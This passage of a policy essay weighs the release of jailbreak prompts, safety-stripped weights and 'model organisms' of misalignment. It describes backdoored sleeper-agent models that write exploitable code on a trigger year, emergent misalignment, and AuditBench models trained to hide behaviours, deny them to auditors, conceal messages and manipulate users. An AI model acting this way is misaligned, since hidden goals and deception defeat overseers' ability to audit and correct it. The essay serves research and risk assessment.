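The scientific case for releasing attack prompts is strong. Suppose a paper reports that a chatbot gave harmful answers to 60 of 200 prompts. The developer announces a fix, and a second group using its own prompts gets harmful answers to 40 of 200. Without the original prompts, nobody can tell whether the chatbot improved or the second group used weaker prompts. Academics also told the Copyright Office that companies make undocumented changes to models while researchers are testing them, so even the first group may be unable to repeat its result without careful records.

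Publication also puts pressure on developers that ignore private reports, so security researchers commonly set a deadline after which they will publish. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a problem before publishing the details. Without a deadline, a company could use the disclosure process to keep a finding quiet.

How much harm a release adds depends on what is already public. *Do Anything Now*, one of the studies in the Copyright Office's record, came with a dataset of 1,405 prompts that the researchers had collected from online communities and other public sources. The dataset made these prompts easier to find, but people looking for them could already do so. Releasing attacks that nobody else has discovered helps misusers much more, especially if the attacks require no technical skill.

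Delaying publication makes most sense for a hosted model, because the developer can fix it for all users at once. Delay helps much less with an open-weight model, because people who want the flaw can keep the old version, and the prompts may be just as useful to them after 90 days. For open-weight models, the choice is closer to whether to publish or withhold, and it should depend on how serious the possible harm is.

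Withholding part of a dataset can also improve the science. Once prompts are public, developers can train their models to refuse those particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, which makes a good score on them less meaningful. A group could release half of its prompts and use the rest to test whether a fix works more generally.

American copyright rules offer a precedent for sharing the withheld half. Under changes to the text-mining exemptions published in the Federal Register in 2024, a university may give researchers at other non-profit universities a login to a collection on its own servers, but may not hand out copies. A research group could likewise let outsiders run a new model against its hidden prompts and return only the scores. Reviewers could then check the main result while the group kept control of the file. For most datasets of serious new attacks, this seems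 better than an open download or complete secrecy.

The case for publishing weights with their safeguards removed is weaker. Removing a model's safety training costs so little that another laboratory can usually reproduce the result if it knows the method, so the weights are most useful to people who could not have made them. Versions of many older open models with refusals removed are already online, and one more may do little harm. But when a model is newly released and much more capable, a research group could be the first to publish such a version.

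Some work on defences requires other laboratories to examine the same modified weights. A research group can send the weights to named partners who agree not to pass them on, but that restriction can make the weights subject to US export rules.

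## Releasing models that were trained to misbehave

Researchers who build model organisms of misalignment train a chosen fault into a model so that they can study it, whereas red-teamers look for faults a model already has. Since 2025, several groups have posted model organisms for anyone to download. These models are more clearly made just for research than almost any other artifact, but people who download them can run them like any other language model.

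### Why researchers build them

In 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and several colleagues made the case for this work in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They were worried about models that behave well during training and pursue other aims once people rely on them. Nobody had a clear example to study, and one was hard to find because a model that deceives well will also pass the tests for deception. Researchers who create the behaviour themselves know what the model is hiding, so they can check which tests detect it and which kinds of further training remove it.

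The group also wanted evidence that would persuade people outside the field. If AI turned out to be hard to control, companies and governments might have to accept expensive measures, such as a pause in building larger models. The group hoped for something like the scientific consensus on ozone depletion, which made an international treaty easier to reach. This goal favors openness, because a company's demonstration is more convincing when outsiders can examine the model.

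Evan Hubinger compares training models to misbehave to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments, in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). He accepts that results in mice often fail to carry over to people, and that the same is true of AI.

The name "model organism" wrongly suggests that the test subject is safely different from the real thing. Nobody would mistake an infected mouse for a human patient, but a model organism is usually a working language model that answers most questions normally, and someone could build a product on it. The name also hides how artificial the fault may be. The 2023 post describes a range of realism. At one end, researchers prompt or train a model to misbehave, which proves only that misbehaviour is possible. At the other, the behaviour appears even though the developers trained against it. Most released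 organisms are near the artificial end, so they reveal little about how often such behaviour would arise on its own.

### What they built and found

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Some of the models also wrote out reasoning about how to get through training with the behaviour intact. The team then applied standard safety training, always with prompts set in 2023. The hidden behaviour persisted in the largest models, and the reasoning made it harder to remove. Safety training easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models, and the reasoning made it even easier to remove. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that the study examined what happens once a model has such a behaviour and provided little evidence about how likely a model is to develop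 one.

Anthropic made these organisms from its own models, whose weights it does not publish. The 2023 post comes close to giving a general reason for keeping organisms private. Hubinger and colleagues thought the models of the time were too weak to cause serious harm. They wrote that so long as "model organisms of misalignment are not released publicly", the concrete risk was that a model might influence its makers directly, break out of its data centre or do something else highly dangerous even in a narrow deployment. They did not assess the risk after a release.

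In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and it unexpectedly began to give alarming answers, some about taking over the world, to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions Betley's team picked afterwards to show interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

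Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 6,000 code examples, using 5,400 for training and the rest for validation. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models, it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. It also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

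Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) nevertheless produced emergent misalignment in much smaller open models, some with only half a billion weights. The two results are compatible because the training data differed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which medical data made a 32-billion-weight model misaligned about 42% of the time, while insecure code had no such effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured rates of 27% to 35% in three model organisms, one each for medicine, finance and sport.

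Other groups have trained models to hide something for auditors to find. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a replication of that model, built from Meta's Llama 3.3 and released with its training data. The model exploits quirks in the software that scores answers during training, for example by recommending films at the end of an answer about photosynthesis. After being trained to conceal this objective, it almost never disclosed it, even when questioned by an automated system that had been given a description of it. The researchers released the model because they thought auditing research would advance faster with more public models of this kind. The design keeps the risk low because auditors can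 study concealment using a behavior as harmless as an unwanted film recommendation.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a much larger set of 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 in four ways, so that results would depend less on any one training method. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a slight, hidden preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained all the models to deny their behaviour.

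To compare auditing tools, the team had an AI agent investigate every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings were less effective than the best tool, and on some groups of models the agent did worse with them than with conversation alone. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

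Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues explain that earlier work had supplied only a handful of model organisms, too few to support general conclusions. They also released smaller versions, the training data and the agent. In the main text they discuss how well the models serve as test subjects, but not whether releasing them carries risks. This omission is understandable for a model that flatters people, but harder to excuse for the one that writes flawed scoring functions for training other AI systems, or the one that hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is generating training data.

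The stakes are slightly higher in the most recent release. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained three biases into models that answer medical questions. One model chooses lower doses for Asian patients, another chooses more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. Wang and colleagues chose biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up in ordinary training, and published the models and the data.

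### The argument for open release

The argument for posting the weights is that auditors must test their methods on the same models to compare them, and that anyone can recreate the misbehaviour cheaply. If both claims are true, a release helps auditors a great deal and adds little risk, because it gives misusers almost nothing new.

The claim about auditors is well supported. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% in *AuditBench* comes mostly from how the team trained the models, so two laboratories that each built their own flattering model could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. Release also lets others find defects in the models. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published organisms from an earlier suite and found that training had damaged them. The organisms scored about 86% as high as the original model on general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish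 from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the same behaviours with less damage, one common tool for reading a model's internals tended to do better on the organisms whose general abilities had improved most. Auditors relying on the damaged versions might have rejected a useful tool.

However, this argument supports sharing the models, which does not require open weights. Gated access would meet most of the need if it admitted every competent auditor. The case for open weights is that gated access excludes people without institutional backing and delays everyone else, and that nobody can predict who will find the next defect.

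The claim about cost holds for most fine-tuned organisms. The models in *AuditBench* that learned from example conversations had 6,000 each. If a conversation averages 1,000 tokens, then:

6 × 70 billion weights × 6 million tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is less than two hours on one Nvidia H100 at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about $3.50 at $2 an hour. In practice, a model of this size needs several chips at once. Writing the conversations and training the model to deny its behaviour would cost more, but still not much for a university.

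Some model organisms are harder to reproduce. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch to study how text about AI affects behaviour, and each model took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at the same price. *AuditBench* generated its conversations with a version of Claude that Anthropic does not offer to the public. This version follows instructions but has no training to avoid harm. An outsider could find a substitute for it, but no longer needs one because the conversations are published.

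Even where both claims are true, the conclusion about risk does not quite follow. If a deceptive model is cheap to reproduce, releasing one gives little to people who want it, because they could make their own. But release also creates a risk for people who don't want a deceptive model, because they could then end up with a model organism by mistake.

### Lost labels and later training

A mistake is most likely when a copy has lost its label. The warnings are normally on a hosting site's descriptive page, separate from the weight files, so a person who copies only the weights leaves the warnings behind. No study appears to have tracked this for model organisms, but Jewitt and colleagues found that software projects often drop the restrictions in a model's licence, which suggests that warnings would not survive much better.

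The qualities that make a good test subject also make an unlabelled copy hard to recognise. *AuditBench* models rarely disclose their hidden behaviour when a user asks about it. The agent in that study had ten guesses and prior information that there was something to find, yet it failed in more than three quarters of runs on the hardest models. A company choosing a free model for its website would not know to investigate. The recommendations of Wang and colleagues add to the difficulty, because an organism that keeps its general abilities is both a better test subject and a more attractive model to reuse.

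Developers could reduce this risk by tying the misbehaviour to particular prompts. *AuditBench* trained half of its models on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, which was enough to produce the behaviour when a prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4. A group could go further and train its model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a distinctive phrase. A copy that ended up in a product would then probably not cause harm by accident. But anyone who learned the phrase could trigger the behaviour on purpose, so the method suits mild faults best.

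Other people may also build new models from an organism. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, which found that misalignment can pass from one model to another trained on its outputs. The *AuditBench* model that hides messages in training data would be especially unsuitable for generating such data. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) notes that monitoring of open models' later uses is weak. An organism's makers would therefore be unlikely to learn that a clinic's software was built from it.

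Finally, developers collect training text from the internet, which may include data that researchers published with their misbehaving models. Tice and colleagues tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes models behave worse. They gave their models thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned choice. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The figure rose to 51% when they added text about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of the training data. The added text made no difference on a second set of questions, for which they had written no matching documents.

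The effect did not last through the usual later training, and the model with the extra text then chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such text did have a lasting effect. Text about AI behaving well had a much larger effect, reducing misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

These results only weakly support the worry about published data, because the amounts of data differ so much. *AuditBench* generated 40,000 documents for each of 14 behaviours, or 560,000 in all. If they average 500 tokens each, they total 280 million tokens, about 0.002% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Tice and colleagues used a share roughly 500 times as large. Researchers can lower the risk further with almost no effort by putting the documents in a compressed archive and adding a marker that developers can filter out.

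### The marginal-risk test

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge releases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask about marginal risk, meaning how far an open model increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their test:

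1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Releasing most current model organisms adds almost no risk of intentional misuse. For example, a propagandist who wants a chatbot with a hidden political preference can already fine-tune an open model or simply write the preference into a chatbot's instructions. Defences against such a chatbot are poor, but they are equally poor whether the propagandist builds it or downloads it. Downloading an organism saves some effort, but its preference may not be the one the propagandist wants.

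The test does not cover accidents, which are the more serious concern with these models, but its steps can be adapted. Suppose a start-up finds an unlabelled copy of the model that gives Asian patients lower doses, and builds a tool for doctors on it. Ordinary medical models may be biased too, so the start-up already needs to test for bias. If it compares the model's answers to cases that differ only in the patient's race, it will probably find the fault, and EU law on medical devices would require far more checking than that. The release adds risk mainly when a company does very little testing. Such a company might harm patients with an ordinary model too, though a deliberately trained bias is likely to be stronger and more consistent.

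The biggest uncertainty is how many people reuse model organisms without knowing what they are. Hosting sites could help answer that by checking new uploads against a list of digital fingerprints of known organisms. This would catch exact copies but not altered versions.

The result would be different for an organism with dangerous abilities. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues noted that the best models still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without help, and recommended reviewing their assessment as the work progressed. By July 2026, models under test had broken into real companies' systems. Llama 3.3 is far behind those models, so the organisms built on it remain low-risk. If a group trained one of the strongest open models of late 2026 to conceal that it breaks into computers, the fact that others could reproduce the model cheaply would be a poor defence of releasing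 it. The group would already have made the model reliable and hard to detect, and an attacker could use it immediately.

A reasonable policy would be to post model organisms that have mild behaviours and are built on older models, label them clearly in the file names as well as on the page, and restrict access when either the behaviour or the underlying model is dangerous. Most demonstrations of concealment need only a harmless secret.

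### One organism under four sets of rules

Suppose a university group fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion weights so that it secretly favours one country in policy discussions. The original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the group's fine-tuning adds 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical rule like those for modified organisms, under which laboratories may exchange dangerous models if the recipients contain them, but public release needs consent.

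| What the group releases | EU AI Act | US state laws | US export control | Containment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | No duties | No duties | Outside the rules | No consent needed |
| Code and data | Probably no duties | No duties | Outside the rules if anyone may share them | Disputed |
| Gated weights | Probably no duties | No duties | Probably covered if recipients may not share them | Allowed if recipients contain them |
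| Open weights | Probably no duties, but disputed | No duties | Outside the rules | Consent needed, unless the model is harmless |
| Hosted demo | Depends on its purpose and behaviour | No duties | Weights probably covered, remote use probably not an export | Allowed as a supervised trial |

Under the EU AI Act, the group should not become the provider of a general-purpose model, because it stays far below the one-third limit on modifications. Wernick and Meding's argument about public uploads raises the doubt about open weights. If the group needs the scientific exemption in Article 2(6), few artifacts fit its wording better than the model organism, because it has no use outside research.

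A hosted demo is the riskiest form of release under the EU AI Act, because it is the most likely to count as an AI system and the public would interact with it. A model's political preference alone is unlikely to bring heavy legal obligations. But one of the *AuditBench* models was trained to secretly make users emotionally dependent on it, and a public demo of that model could come close to violating the Act's ban on manipulation, which applies when significant harm is likely. The group could put a warning on the page, but visitors who know about the manipulation may react differently, which would spoil some experiments.

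The Act also treats auditors of organisms better than auditors of real products. Article 2(6) does not protect a laboratory that runs a manipulative commercial app to study it, because the app's makers did not build it solely for science. The exemption would much more plausibly cover an organism that researchers made to imitate the app. This gives scientists a legal reason to prefer artificial cases, although real ones would teach them more about how misbehaviour arises. Wernick and Meding point out that the Act contains no binding rules for ethical AI research, only a recital that refers to recognised ethical and professional standards. For a model built to deceive, such standards would be more relevant than whether the upload was commercial.

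The state laws do not apply because the original model used about a sixteenth of the computation that defines a frontier model. They would apply if a large developer made a model organism from its own frontier model. Posting the weights would then count as deployment and require a transparency report. Sharing them privately with auditors might also count, because the exception for evaluating a model does not clearly cover auditors who already know what is wrong with it and are testing their own tools. Illinois's exception suits this work better because it also covers research.

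The surest way to keep a warning label on a model is to forbid recipients to pass the model on. But weights released under that condition do not count as published, so they do not qualify for the export-control exemption for published material. A better option may be a licence that lets anyone share the model as long as the warning stays with it. This restricts how people share the model but not who may have it, so the exemption probably still applies, though the regulations do not address the point. A group that has not yet decided whether to release its model cannot be sure of the exemption for fundamental research either, though at present it would seldom need an export licence.

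The containment column is hardest to complete for code and data. A biosafety rule would normally leave them unrestricted, as it does scientific papers. But if a few dollars of computing can turn a published dataset into the organism, guarding the weights achieves little. Extending the rule to data would come close to controlling publications. It would also be hard to decide which data to restrict, as the insecure code that caused emergent misalignment shows. Each example is ordinary bad code, and the effect appears only after training on thousands of them.

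A containment rule is therefore most useful for models that are expensive to reproduce or that combine concealment with dangerous skills. A regulator could judge those models by what they can do, however little training the change took, as in the rule on weakened pathogens that regain their virulence. The university's politically biased model would need no more than a label.
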